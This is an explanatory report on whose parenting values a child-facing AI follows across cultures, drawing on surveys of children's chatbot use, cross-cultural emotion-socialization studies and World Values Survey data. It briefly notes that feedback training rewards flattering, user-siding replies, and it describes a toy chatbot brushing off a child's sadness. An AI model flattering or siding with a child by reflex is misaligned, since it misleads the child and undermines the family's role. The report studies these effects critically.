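# Whose Parenting Values Should a Child-Facing AI Follow Across Cultures?

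## How does an AI that talks to children end up with views on upbringing?

Child-facing AI is any AI system that talks with people under 18, whether or not its makers designed it for them. This includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, companion apps, tutoring programs and talking toys. Children bring these systems their homework, quarrels, worries and complaints about relatives. An answer to a complaint about a parent relies on some idea of how children should grow up, including how far they should obey, what they should do with anger and what they owe their family. Families and societies disagree about this, and the same model may answer children from all of them.

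The kinds of product overlap. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes companions as products that offer connection, friendship and emotional support, and assistants as tools for tasks, information and learning. It adds that the two are converging, since both now offer memory, personalisation and a human-like manner. Tutors can also end up handling personal questions. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, gives an invented but ordinary example of a pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks the same program why a friend has stopped speaking to them.

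The products may also share an underlying model. Gabbo, a cuddly toy from Curio, contains a voice-activated chatbot from OpenAI, according to UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation*. Companies also add general chatbots to apps that children already have. Vosloo and Aptel (2025) note in *Beyond algorithms* that Meta put its chatbot into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, after which India quickly became the chatbot's largest market.

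### How many children ask for advice or comfort

*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, compares children's use with that of adults, two thirds of whom use chatbots. The best recent figures for the rest of the world come from three other surveys. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) covers internet users in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia, with about 1,000 children in each country. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), and eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children.

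| Where | Ages | Fieldwork | Have used AI | Personal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8–17 | Aug–Sept 2026 | 81% in the past six months | 9% of users, for company or someone to talk to | Ofcom, via Children of the Digital Age |
| Ten countries | 12–17 | Ended early 2025 | 38% | 11% of users, for advice on worries | UNICEF Innocenti |
| United States | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% | 12% of all teens, for emotional support or advice | McClain and colleagues |
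| Australia | 10–17 | Feb–Mar 2026 | 78% (assistants) | 22% of users, to chat about feelings or challenges | eSafety |

The figures in the last column are hard to compare because the surveys asked different groups different questions. The American 12% is a share of all teenagers, equivalent to nearly one in five of those who use chatbots. UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) reports that more than 2 million children, "or 1 in 10", take their worries to AI. This is a tenth of the children who use AI, since the ten countries have at least 20 million such children. Accounts of the British figure also differ, with Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* giving the 81% for ages 11 to 17.

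The wording of survey questions matters even more. Few children say they want company from a chatbot, but a third of Australian users had asked one what to do in a situation. Only 8% of Australian children had used an AI companion, but half of those who had used an ordinary assistant had used it for something personal or social. A developer who thinks about upbringing only when designing a companion app will therefore miss most of the conversations where it comes up.

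Parents are often absent from their children's use of AI. In the ten countries, 12% of parents or caregivers had ever used AI, compared with 38% of the children. About half of American parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. None of these surveys covers children under eight, though toys like Gabbo reach three-year-olds.

### One message, three replies

Suppose a seven-year-old writes: "Grandma says big boys don't cry. I hate her." A model could reply in many ways. Here is one:

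> "You sound really angry with Grandma, and maybe hurt as well. It's okay to cry, and that goes for boys too. Do you want to tell me what happened?"

This is emotion coaching, which means treating a child's negative feelings as valuable, naming them and helping the child manage them. The reply is based on the assumption that understanding anger is better for a child than getting rid of it. It also contradicts Grandma to her grandson on a point of fact and manners while she is out of the room, and it invites the boy to keep confiding in the AI.

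A different reply puts calm and the relationship first:

> "That was a hard moment. Let's take three slow breaths. When you feel calmer, you could sit next to Grandma for a bit, or draw her a picture."

The reply treats anger as a disturbance that passes and gives priority to the bond between two people who will be eating dinner together. It takes no side on whether boys may cry. Many parents would call that tactful. Others would object that it answers the boy's real grievance with a breathing exercise and leaves him to make the peace.

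Or the model could uphold respect for elders:

> "Hate is a very strong word for someone who looks after you. Grandma has lived a long time, and she wants you to grow up strong. Say sorry for being angry, and then ask her what she meant."

On this view, a child should defer to an older relative before hearing her reasons, and growing up means learning to restrain his feelings. The reply does allow him to ask for her reasons afterwards. But it also presents Grandma's motives as good, which the model has no way to verify, and it doesn't challenge her rule about boys.

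None of the three responses is cruel, and loving adults somewhere would give each of them. Researchers have done a good deal of work on how people in different cultures judge such responses. An AI could also mix them by saying, "You can cry and still speak kindly to Grandma." This would be a compromise on manners, but the AI would still be siding against Grandma on crying.

A model can't stay out of the matter, as a cautious company might prefer, because the boy is waiting for an answer and silence is also a response. If the model says "I can't talk about that, please ask a grown-up you trust", he learns that anger at his family is a forbidden topic, and the nearest grown-up may be Grandma. Cambridge researchers recorded real cases of this kind when they watched three- to five-year-olds play with Gabbo. Dezeen (2026) reports that when a five-year-old told the toy "I love you", it replied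 in words better suited to an adult who had broken the terms of service: "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

Changing the subject also teaches a child something. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes an exchange in which a three-year-old said "I'm sad" and Gabbo replied: "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The toy had misheard, so nobody had chosen this as a way to treat sadness, but a three-year-old cannot tell such an error from a deliberate response. The researchers noted that the reply may still have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. Psychologists call it minimization when someone deliberately plays down a child's distress, as in "it's nothing to cry about".

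How much any of this shapes a child is unknown. Vosloo and Aptel wrote in 2025 that little was known about the effects of chatbots on children's social and emotional development, especially in the long term. The stronger evidence on persuasion concerns adults. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes an October 2026 paper on two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The paper concluded that AI can persuade people to take political actions. Persuading an adult to sign a petition is very different from changing how a boy feels about his grandmother, who is there every day and can hug him. One reply probably does very little, but the same leaning repeated in answer after answer, across millions of children, is a reason for concern.

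### Where the leaning comes from

A model can be said to have a "view" on upbringing if its replies to many messages like the boy's tend to favor the same approach. This can happen even if nobody at the company has an opinion about grandmothers.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The text includes parenting manuals, advice columns, sermons, novels and forum threads about in-laws, so the model learns to continue the boy's message in any of the three ways above. How likely it is to use each one depends on what people wrote, in which languages, and which texts the developer kept. Little of the text reflects families who don't write about how they raise their children.

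Feedback then narrows the range. Developers show raters pairs of replies, ask which is better, and fit a scoring model to the choices. In the standard formula, the odds that a rater prefers one reply to another equal *e* raised to the difference between the replies' scores. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour.

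This step can turn a slight majority preference into nearly uniform behavior. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the validating reply to the one about respect, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model at first gives the two equally often. With the penalty weight at 0.1, a common choice, the theoretical end point of training raises those odds to the tenth power, so the model would give the validating reply about 58 times as often as the other. Real training stops short of that point but moves the model in the same direction, so the finished model barely reflects the two in five raters who disagreed.

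What raters reward also matters. Vosloo and Aptel noted that human reviewers seem swayed by a model's personality, and that some flattery earns higher scores. Such scoring favors a warm reply that takes the user's side, which in the example is the boy's. Developers can have another model do part of the judging by grading replies against written principles, but the grader's own leanings then carry over to the model being trained.

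Written rules of behaviour are another source of these views. Vosloo and Aptel give the example of Anthropic, which has used what it calls character training to instil traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness in its model Claude. None of these traits concerns child-rearing. But when a seven-year-old complains about an elder, a rule that sounds harmless for adults, such as "respect the user's choices" or "take the user's feelings seriously", becomes a position on how to bring up children, quite possibly one that its writers never considered.

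The last influence is the instructions from whoever builds the product, usually a block of text that the model receives before the child's first message and that the child never sees. "Keep the mood cheerful" makes the model more likely to change the subject. "Encourage children to talk to their family" makes it more likely to send the boy back to Grandma, and "Discuss only fractions" makes it refuse. On Meta's platforms, users can also create a persona, choose whether it acts as a mentor or an entertainer, and share it with others. The same underlying model can therefore respond differently in a toy and in a tutor, though its earlier training still guides whatever the instructions leave open. Researchers have begun to measure which way current models lean without such instructions.

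### What parents value, what helps children, and who decides

Arguments about which reply is right tend to run together three different questions.

One question is what parents value. Researchers can answer it, at least roughly, by surveying and interviewing parents in a given place about what they hope for in a child and how they would respond to a crying boy. A second question is what benefits children. Answering it requires evidence about consequences, ideally from studies that follow children over years, and some standard of what counts as doing well. A boy who grows up calm and dutiful but seldom says what he feels has done well by some standards and badly by others. A third question is who is entitled to decide what this boy is told about crying. The candidates include his parents, his grandmother if she is raising him, the boy himself as he gets older, the state and the company that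 made the model. This is a moral and political question, so no survey or experiment can settle it.

What most parents believe, what benefits the child, and who has the authority to decide are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. Even if nine in ten parents in a country agreed with Grandma, their sons would not necessarily be better off for it. Good evidence that boys do better when adults accept their tears would not by itself entitle a software company to correct their grandmothers. And if parents do have the authority, they can still use it badly. Two shortcuts are especially tempting for developers. Those who say "We respect local values" infer what this child should hear from what most parents in his country think, without considering his welfare or his own family's opinion. Those who say "We follow the experts" treat a finding about what benefits children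 as permission to overrule their families. In the meantime, the question of authority is settled by accident, because the training and product instructions determine what the boy reads.

### Pluralism and relativism

Anyone who accepts that a loving adult could give any of the three replies is close to value pluralism, the view that conflicting ways of living, including ways of raising children, can each be reasonable. People often confuse this with relativism, the view that a practice is right or wrong only by the standards of some society or person, and that there is no further standard for judging those standards.

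Suppose the boy's family beats him for crying, and the neighbours approve. A relativist who ties morality to the community has to say that the beating is right in that community. A pluralist can accept coaching, calming and teaching respect as decent ways to treat an angry seven-year-old and still say that beating him is wrong everywhere.

Relativism does not guarantee tolerance, though people sometimes adopt it because it seems the more tolerant view. If a society's standards require imposing its child-rearing practices on everyone else, then imposing them is right by those standards. Relativism also depends on identifying which society's standards apply, but a boy whose mother and grandmother come from different countries belongs to no single society.

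The relativist can fairly reply that the pluralist must say where the reasonable range ends, and that people tend to draw that line around the habits they grew up with. A pluralist at an AI company in California should worry about this, and so should use evidence and involve people from other places when drawing the line. But this tendency is no reason to think that beating a child for crying falls within the reasonable range.

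Relativism and pluralism lead to different model designs. A relativist model identifies the local norm and applies it. A pluralist model rules out some replies for every child and accepts several others, but it must still select one of the acceptable replies to show the boy.

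## How do cultures differ in teaching children about feelings?

Psychologists call the ways adults teach children which emotions to feel, show and restrain "emotion socialization". Most of the theory comes from the United States. In a well-known model from 1998, Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues described three ways parents teach children about emotions. Parents react to a child's feelings, express their own, and talk about feelings, naming them and explaining what causes them. A father who shouts when he is frustrated, for example, teaches his child something about anger even if he never mentions it. According to the model, these all affect how upset a child gets and how well the child can calm down, which in turn affects the child's behaviour and friendships. Culture is included in the model as one influence on what parents do.

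In 1996, John Gottman and his colleagues gave the field its most familiar contrast, between emotion coaching and emotion dismissing. Coaching parents see a child's anger or sadness as a chance to teach, while dismissing parents see these feelings as unimportant or threatening and ignore, minimize or punish them. The idea had narrow origins. According to the research review *Parental beliefs about children's emotions within and across sociocultural contexts* (2025), Gottman's group drew on earlier work about how parents and children talk, popular parenting books, and interviews with predominantly White parents in the American Midwest, mostly from white-collar families.

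The contrast may not fit other families. It puts ignoring a child's feelings and punishing a child for them in the same category, and it leaves out parents who teach a child to master anger because they take it very seriously. Still, the review links coaching to better control of emotions, behaviour and relations with other children. It also describes Tuning in to Kids, a group of courses that teach parents to coach. The courses improved children's understanding of emotion and reduced internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression, and externalizing problems, such as aggression.

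German psychologist Gisela Trommsdorff explained why such results might not hold across cultures in an essay for *Culture and the Development of Emotions* (2006), a collection from ISSBD, an international society of developmental psychologists. Showing a feeling is a form of honesty where people see the self mainly as independent, but where they see it mainly through relationships, a feeling also involves other people, and holding it back can be considerate. Cultures also value particular emotions differently. Americans tend to see shame as bad for a child's self-esteem, but a Chinese parent may welcome it as a sign that the child cares what others expect and means to do better. Trommsdorff concluded that open talk about feelings might not build emotional competence everywhere, and that psychologists should learn the local ideal before treating a child's restraint as a warning sign.

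### How researchers score a parent's reply

Many of the numbers in this field come from one American questionnaire, the Coping with Children's Negative Emotions Scale. Parents read 12 scenes in which a child is upset and rate how likely they would be to respond in each of six ways, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In one scene, the child falls off a bike, breaks it and cries. The examples below follow the wording in *Mothers’ Attachment Representations and Children’s Brain Structure*, a study that used the scale.

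| Kind of response | What the parent might do about the bike | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive encouragement | Say that it's OK to cry | Supportive |
| Emotion-focused | Comfort the child and try to make him forget the accident | Supportive |
| Problem-focused | Help him work out how to get the bike fixed | Supportive |
| Minimizing | Tell him he is overreacting | Unsupportive |
| Punitive | Threaten to keep him off the bike unless he stops crying | Unsupportive |
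| Distress | Become anxious or upset as well | Unsupportive |

Researchers usually combine the first three into one score and the last three into another. The labels "supportive" and "unsupportive" come from American studies, so researchers who use them with a translated questionnaire also apply an American judgement to the country they are studying.

The supportive half is broader than Gottman's idea of coaching. Trying to make a child forget an accident counts as much as telling him he may cry, so a breathing exercise for the boy who was angry with his grandmother would probably count as supportive too. Explaining to him why he shouldn't hate her fits none of the six categories. Researchers working with Hong Kong families added a category for such replies called training, which means telling a child that a reaction is inappropriate and giving a social or moral reason. Chan, Kathuria and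 colleagues (2026), in *Maternal emotion socialization in Chinese, Indian, and European American families*, describe a similar change in India, where researchers split problem-focused responses into solving the problem and explaining it. Indian mothers explained more than White American mothers did and encouraged children less to express their feelings.

### Anger in Nepal and Gujarat

Cole, Tamang and Shrestha (2006), in *Cultural variations in the socialization of young children's anger and shame*, watched how adults treated 119 children aged three to five in Tamang and Brahman villages in Nepal, rather than using questionnaires, which record what parents expect to do. They also interviewed 14 village elders about what makes a child competent. Tamang adults rebuked angry children, but reasoned with children who seemed ashamed and gave in to them. Brahman adults reasoned with angry children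 and gave in to them, but ignored shame.

Tamang adults hold that a competent child is socially graceful and never angry. *Culture and Children's Emotional Development*, a textbook chapter, traces this to a Buddhist ideal of keeping the *sem*, or mind-heart, calm, and to a belief that negative emotion disrupts relationships. Tamang parents respond to a baby's distress, but after about age two they often ignore or scold an angry child, and they seldom explain. Cole and colleagues related the Brahman pattern to the privileges and duties of high caste.

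Both communities lean towards interdependence in Trommsdorff's division, yet adults in one scold the behaviour that adults in the other indulge. Someone who knew only that a child lives in Nepal, or comes from a "collectivist" culture, could not tell how the adults at home treat anger.

The adults' reactions also would not predict how the child will behave later. Cole, Bruschi and Tamang had already interviewed 223 Tamang, Brahman and American schoolchildren for *Cultural differences in children's emotional reactions* (2002). Tamang children were more likely to respond to a difficult situation with shame, while Brahman and American children reported anger. But Brahman children were the most likely to keep a negative feeling to themselves. These children were older than those in the villages study, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that Brahman children learn restraint from something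 other than rebukes, perhaps from watching how adults behave. That is the second of Eisenberg's three routes, and a questionnaire about reactions would miss it.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the differences within a single home are just as informative. In *Asian Indian Mothers' Emotion Socialization and Child Emotion Expression as a Function of Context*, Raval, Daga and colleagues (2016) presented imaginary situations about schoolwork and relationships to 146 suburban, middle-class young adolescents and their mothers. The mothers found sadness significantly more acceptable than anger, and found both more acceptable when the trouble was with another person than when it was academic. They reported more scolding and more practical solutions for academic trouble, and more explaining, coaxing and distraction for trouble with people. The children said they showed sadness more than anger.

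A Gujarati mother in this sample therefore doesn't respond to all feelings in the same way. She might coax a daughter who has fallen out with a friend but scold the same daughter for sulking over a mark. The mothers were responding to imagined scenes and came from one prosperous group, so their answers can't represent India as a whole. These answers do show that a description such as "Indian parents discourage negative emotion" leaves out most of what someone would need to know to imitate those parents.

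### Chinese and American mothers

Chan and colleagues compared 30 mothers in Beijing, 32 in Hong Kong, 50 in urban India and about 80 European American mothers in Ohio and Michigan, all with children aged about one and a half to six. The figures below for the Chinese and American groups are standard deviations above or below the average of the whole sample, adjusted for the child's age and sex and the mother's education.

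| Response | Beijing | Hong Kong | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting (emotion-focused) | +1.29 | +0.39 | −0.14 |
| Helping with the problem | +0.70 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| Minimizing | +0.52 | +0.92 | −0.42 |
| Training | +0.77 | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| Becoming distressed | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.20 |

Both Chinese groups minimized and trained more than the Americans, as expected from earlier research. But the Beijing mothers also comforted their children and helped with the problem more than either of the other groups. Some of this may come from a tendency to choose high ratings, though their low score for distress suggests that isn't the whole explanation. These answers suggest that a mother who tells her son it's no big deal may well comfort him too.

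The study is small and merges two projects. Mothers in China and Ohio filled in a questionnaire, while those in India and Michigan answered interview questions. The merged data cover only the kinds of response that both methods captured. These did not include encouraging a child to express feelings, which is the habit most people have in mind when they contrast American with Chinese parents. The training questions also had low internal consistency in Beijing, where nearly all the mothers had a degree.

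The most surprising result is that Beijing mothers rated expressive goals higher than European American mothers did, at 5.04 against 4.41 on a six-point scale. These goals included a child being able to express feelings, and the reasons for them, in front of elders. The European American mothers did score lowest on relational goals, such as a child being able to control feelings to protect a relationship, at 4.50 against just over 5 for the Asian groups. Across the sample, mothers who cared a lot about harmony tended to care about expression too, with a correlation of 0.44 between the two kinds of goal.

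Other evidence fits the older picture better. In *Parental emotion socialization in Chinese and US families* (2021), a Virginia Tech thesis on 75 Chinese and 32 American parents of seven- to eleven-year-olds, the Americans reported more supportive and fewer unsupportive responses to their children's emotions. The Chinese parents believed more strongly that children can use emotions to manipulate their parents and that parents have to know all about their child's emotions. A parent with the second belief may care less about what a chatbot says about crying than about the child telling the chatbot first.

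What parents do also doesn't always reflect what they value. For *Maternal Meta-Emotion Philosophy Across Cultures* (2026), Chan and colleagues interviewed the Chinese mothers and some of the American ones about times they dismissed a child's feelings. The Chinese mothers talked more than the American mothers about training, meaning moral values, life lessons and the social rules for showing emotion. But the Hong Kong mothers worried more than those in Beijing about what other people would think, and talked more often about being unable to change their own dismissive habits. A model that copied the average Hong Kong response would partly be copying behavior that Hong Kong mothers wish they did less.

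### Which replies go with fewer problems?

The largest recent synthesis is a meta-analysis by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Distinct parental emotion socialization strategies and contextual moderators*. It pooled 1,050 effect sizes from 133 studies. Each effect size measures how closely one kind of parental response is associated with internalizing problems in children and adolescents. Children whose parents respond supportively have somewhat fewer of these problems (a correlation of −0.148, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association), and children whose parents respond unsupportively have somewhat more (0.199).

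Both associations are modest. If both measures follow a bell curve and families are split at the midpoint for unsupportive responses, about 56 of every 100 children in the more unsupportive half would have more problems than the typical child, compared with 44 in the other half. For supportive responses, the figures are about 45 in the more supportive half and 55 in the less supportive half. Most of the variation in children's problems is unrelated to how their parents respond to tears, at least as far as these measures can detect.

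Supportive strategies may matter even less than that. Brumariu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Parental emotion socialization and internalizing problems in childhood and adolescence*, pooled a smaller set of studies and found almost the same figure for unsupportive behaviour, 0.18, but only −0.06 for supportive behaviour. There is therefore stronger evidence against responding badly to a child's distress than for any particular way of responding well.

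The averages also hide exceptions, and two of them bear directly on what a chatbot would say. Liao and colleagues found that expressive encouragement, the "it's OK to cry" response, did not show the benefit that other supportive strategies did, though many people consider it central to emotion coaching. Permission to cry may do little for a child unless comfort or practical help comes with it. Or parents may encourage expression most when a child is already anxious and bottling things up, which would hide a real benefit. Correlations cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the average for supportive parenting is not evidence that expressive encouragement helps.

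Override, which roughly means distracting children from a feeling or cheering them out of it, was the other strategy that was thought to be supportive but did not show the expected benefit. Researchers have never quite agreed on whether it is supportive, and Chan and colleagues cite a study of Indian immigrant mothers that counted it as unsupportive. Products instructed to keep the mood cheerful will use override often.

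Minimization had a weaker link to internalizing problems than every other unsupportive strategy except ignoring. Combining "you're overreacting" with threats and punishment in one score therefore makes minimizing look worse than it is. The weaker link fits the Beijing mothers, who minimized and comforted, since the same words probably do less damage when help follows them. This doesn't make minimizing good for children, but a developer who calls it harmful because of the combined score is relying on evidence about punishment.

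Liao and colleagues report that the associations for particular strategies varied with the family's sociocultural background, the child's age and gender, and the emotion the parent was responding to. Brumariu and colleagues found very few factors that changed the associations. Combining strategies could have hidden some, because if one strategy matters more in a given place and another matters less, the differences can cancel out.

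One study gives some support to the idea that minimizing hurts American children but not Chinese children. Wang, Chen and Zheng followed 113 Chinese preschoolers for six months and summarized the results for the Child & Family Blog. Parents' unsupportive reactions did not predict how the children were doing at the end. Supportive reactions from fathers predicted more helpful and kind behaviour in all the children, and fewer externalizing problems in those with poor self-control. The researchers suggest that Chinese children may be used to restraint and take unsupportive reactions less hard. But a study of this size can easily miss a small effect, and the parents rated both their own reactions and their children.

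Two studies by Raval and colleagues suggest otherwise. According to the systematic review *Social-Emotional Development of Children in Asia*, one covered 110 mothers and children in India and the other 305 mothers in India and China, with children aged 10 to 12. In both, unsupportive responses went with more behaviour problems, apparently because the children had more trouble managing their emotions. Each study collected its data at a single point in time, so neither can establish which came first. The safest reading is that unsupportive responses are a bad sign in Asia too, though how bad a sign each response is, and at what age, remains unclear.

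Evidence on restraint gives Trommsdorff some support. *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025) pooled 249 articles from 37 countries and regions on how people handle their own feelings. Habitually hiding emotion was more strongly linked to worse mental health in some cultures than in others, particularly in competitive societies and in those that are relaxed about gratifying desires. The link was also stronger in younger samples. This is a reason for caution about teaching children restraint simply because it suits the adults around them, although a trend across samples of different ages does not show that the same holds for seven-year-olds.

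### From a parent's reply to a machine's

If a developer instructed a model to coach every child through their feelings and never minimize them, the results might be good, but this research isn't a reason to expect that.

A child's problems can cause a parent's unsupportive replies as well as result from them, because an anxious or explosive child wears out a parent's patience. The Tuning in to Kids courses are better evidence about cause, since they changed what parents did and the children then had fewer problems. But the parents learned a whole approach, so the results can't show that any one sentence from it helps, especially when a toy says it.

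A parent comforting the child with the broken bike would normally give a hug, and helping with the problem would mean getting the bike mended. A chatbot can only offer words. It also can't confiscate the bike or get upset, so most of what the scale counts as punishment or distress doesn't apply. Its possible responses are mainly encouraging the child to express feelings, comforting verbally, advising, distracting, minimizing and ignoring. For four of these six, Liao and colleagues found either no clear benefit or a comparatively weak link to harm, so the research is least informative about the replies a chatbot can give.

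The timing of comfort also differs. Trommsdorff described Japanese mothers who soothed a small child before the distress showed, and German mothers who responded once it had. A text chatbot can't do what the Japanese mothers did, whatever its instructions, because it has to wait until a child types something. It also tends to reward children who put their feelings into words. The Gujarati mothers adjusted their responses depending on whether the problem was a school mark or a friend, and whether the child was sad or angry. A model could do the same if the child told it these things, but small children often don't.

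If a chatbot coaches a child about feelings and the mother doesn't, the child hears two messages, whereas a course that teaches the mother to coach changes the message at home. *Parental beliefs about children's emotions* reports that the psychologists Julie Dunsmore and Amy Halberstadt argued in 1997 that how children understand emotion depends partly on whether the messages around them match. If a chatbot accepted a Tamang four-year-old's anger while every adult rebuked it, the child might feel relieved or might get into more trouble. Studies of parents can't show which would happen, because almost all of them measured only the parent's response.

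Comfort and practical help are the safest strategies to use across cultures. They are supportive strategies without the awkward exceptions, and the Beijing mothers, who trained and minimized more than the Americans, used them most. A model could say to an upset child, "That sounds hard. What would make it a bit better?" without judging whether the child should be angry. This wouldn't satisfy a committed coach or a Tamang elder, but neither would have much reason to call it harmful.

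There is far less direct evidence about machines. Cambridge researchers recorded how the toy Gabbo answered a sad three-year-old, but a play session cannot show how a year of such answers would affect a child. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign children in more than one community to versions of the same chatbot that encourage them to express their feelings, comfort them, or teach them restraint. They would measure the parents' own habits beforehand. They would have to track more than anxiety and low mood, since a Tamang parent who scolds a child for anger wants a graceful child and a peaceful household. They should also record whether the children kept taking their troubles to their families.

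## Where do parents want obedience, and where independence?

How parents answer an angry child depends partly on what sort of adult they hope to raise. The best-known evidence on those hopes comes from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of people's beliefs about family, religion, work and politics. Interviewers show adults a list of "qualities that children can be encouraged to learn at home" and ask them to choose up to five that are especially important. The current list has 11: good manners, independence, hard work, a feeling of responsibility, imagination, tolerance and respect for others, thrift, determination, religious faith, unselfishness and obedience.

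King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the answers in 24 countries. They come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and from its European sister survey. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but the seventh is still the latest with country figures to compare. The table covers ten of these countries. Its last column, from a separate question, gives the share of adults who agree that grown children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

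| Country | Year | Chose obedience | Chose independence | Duty to care for parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2019 | 3% | 60% | 26% |
| China | 2018 | 6% | 79% | 98% |
| Sweden | 2017–18 | 7% | 66% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | 12% | 53% | 31% |
| United States | 2017 | 21% | 56% | 40% |
| Poland | 2017–18 | 21% | 28% | 72% |
| Indonesia | 2018 | 32% | 54% | 91% |
| Egypt | 2018 | 56% | 14% | 98% |
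| Mexico | 2018 | 57% | 33% | 72% |
| Nigeria | 2017–18 | 58% | 31% | 94% |

In countries where more people chose obedience, fewer tended to choose independence, with a correlation of about −0.7 across all 24 countries. This is partly due to the format, since people could choose only a limited number of qualities. Poland and Indonesia are exceptions. Poles seldom chose either quality, while Indonesians chose independence about as often as Americans did but obedience one and a half times as often.

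Support for family duty doesn't always go with support for obedience. Hardly anyone in China chose obedience, yet almost everyone there, as in Egypt, thinks grown children must look after their parents. Japanese adults are unenthusiastic about both. A child might ask a chatbot "Do I have to do what Dad says?" or "Will I have to look after Dad when he's old?", and adults in the same country may agree far more on one answer than on the other.

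Limiting people to five choices makes them set priorities and avoids a problem with rating scales, which mix real differences with local habits of giving high or low marks. But a low figure doesn't show that people dislike a quality. In Egypt, 96% chose good manners, 82% religious faith, 78% tolerance and 74% responsibility, which left few choices for independence. Japan's 3% for obedience doesn't mean that Japanese adults approve of defiance, since 84% chose good manners, which a child can hardly have while ignoring adults.

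The respondents are also adults in general, including students without children and people whose children left home decades ago. The question doesn't specify the child's age, though many parents want obedience from a four-year-old near a road and something else from a 15-year-old.

### Wealth and schooling

Park and Lau (2016), in *Socioeconomic Status and Parenting Priorities*, combined the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and excluded childless respondents, who made up about 43% of the sample. This left 227,431 parents in 90 nations, interviewed between 1981 and 2008. Park and Lau matched each national sample with that year's figures for income per person, enrolment in education after secondary school, and the share of people living in towns.

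Parents in richer and better-educated countries chose obedience less often and independence more often. For every tenfold rise in national income per person, the share choosing obedience was about 11 percentage points lower and the share choosing independence about 8 points higher. Incomes in the data ranged from $210 to $85,560 per person, so income alone would predict a gap of about 28 points in obedience between the poorest and richest countries. That is half the gap between Nigeria and Japan in the later survey.

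Two psychologists made different predictions about whether parents will want less obedience as countries develop. Patricia Greenfield argued that they should. Families in poor rural communities get by through shared work and fixed roles, which make obedience useful, while city children have to compete at school and for jobs. Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı agreed that wealth makes room for independence, because parents rely less on their children for money. But she thought families could stay emotionally close, and that parents might therefore keep encouraging deference.

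Park and Lau found that parents in poorer countries became more likely over the years to choose independence and also more likely to choose obedience, which fully matched neither prediction. The result is closer to Kağıtçıbaşı's view, since the two goals rose together, but she hadn't predicted a rise in obedience. Park and Lau suggest that political instability may lead parents to want children who obey when there is danger. In rich countries, they found no clear trend in either goal up to 2008.

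Parents' own education also mattered. Among parents in the same country with the same income, a graduate's odds of choosing obedience were a little under half those of a parent who never finished primary school. If half of the least-schooled parents in a country chose obedience, about 30% of the graduates would.

Park and Lau found that a country's wealth, schooling and urbanisation no longer predicted whether a parent chose obedience once they accounted for that parent's own income and education. Nationality may still matter, because countries also differ in religion, history and much else that these three measures leave out. But a developer who explains parents' preference for obedience purely by "culture" is probably attributing some of the effects of income and education to tradition.

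### The East Asian reversal

Psychologists have often described Western parents as raising independent children and East Asian parents as raising obedient ones. *Child Socialization Goals in Western versus East Asian Nations* (Park, Coello and Lau, 2014) tested this with the same question about child qualities, comparing 9,734 parents in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with 9,046 in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States across three survey waves between 1989 and 2010.

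In all three waves, East Asian parents were more likely than Western parents to choose independence and less likely to choose obedience. This reversed the usual contrast, which the researchers had expected to find. Western parents also chose unselfishness and tolerance more often, although the theory had associated these qualities with the East. Only imagination followed the predicted pattern, with more support in the West. The qualities that best separated the two groups were thrift, which East Asian parents favoured, and religious faith, which Western parents favoured. Neither had much to do with the theory.

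The reversal was still present in the seventh wave, when China, Japan and South Korea all had higher figures for independence and lower figures for obedience than any of the four Western countries. These figures cover all adults, not just parents.

The order of the list could explain the reversal only if it swayed East Asian parents more than parents in the other region. Independence came first on the card and obedience last, and people may favour what they read first, but interviewers showed the same order in both regions.

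A bigger worry is that "independence" and its translations may mean different things to different parents. Park and colleagues suggest that East Asian parents may connect independence with self-control and mastery, while Western parents may prize self-expression more. They mention an earlier study in which European American and Puerto Rican mothers both valued independence, but the first group stressed emotional autonomy and the second practical self-reliance. A father in Seoul who picks independence might hope his daughter will do her homework without reminders, but still be appalled if she contradicted her grandmother.

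The surveys therefore refute the idea that East Asian parents mainly want obedient children, but they don't show that these parents want children who are independent in the Californian sense. This fits the Beijing mothers, who valued both expression and harmony. If an AI company gave Chinese or Japanese children more deferential answers out of respect for local values, it would be relying on a stereotype that most parents in those surveys did not endorse.

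### Strictness with and without care

What parents want from children is separate from how they try to get it. To describe how parents try, most researchers use categories from Diana Baumrind, an American psychologist who described three styles of parenting in the 1960s. If a child refuses to go to bed, an authoritarian parent orders the child upstairs and treats a request for reasons as disrespect. An authoritative parent also insists on bedtime, but explains why and listens to the complaint. A permissive parent is affectionate and lets the child stay up. Later researchers placed the styles on two scales, warmth and control, and added a neglectful style that is low on both.

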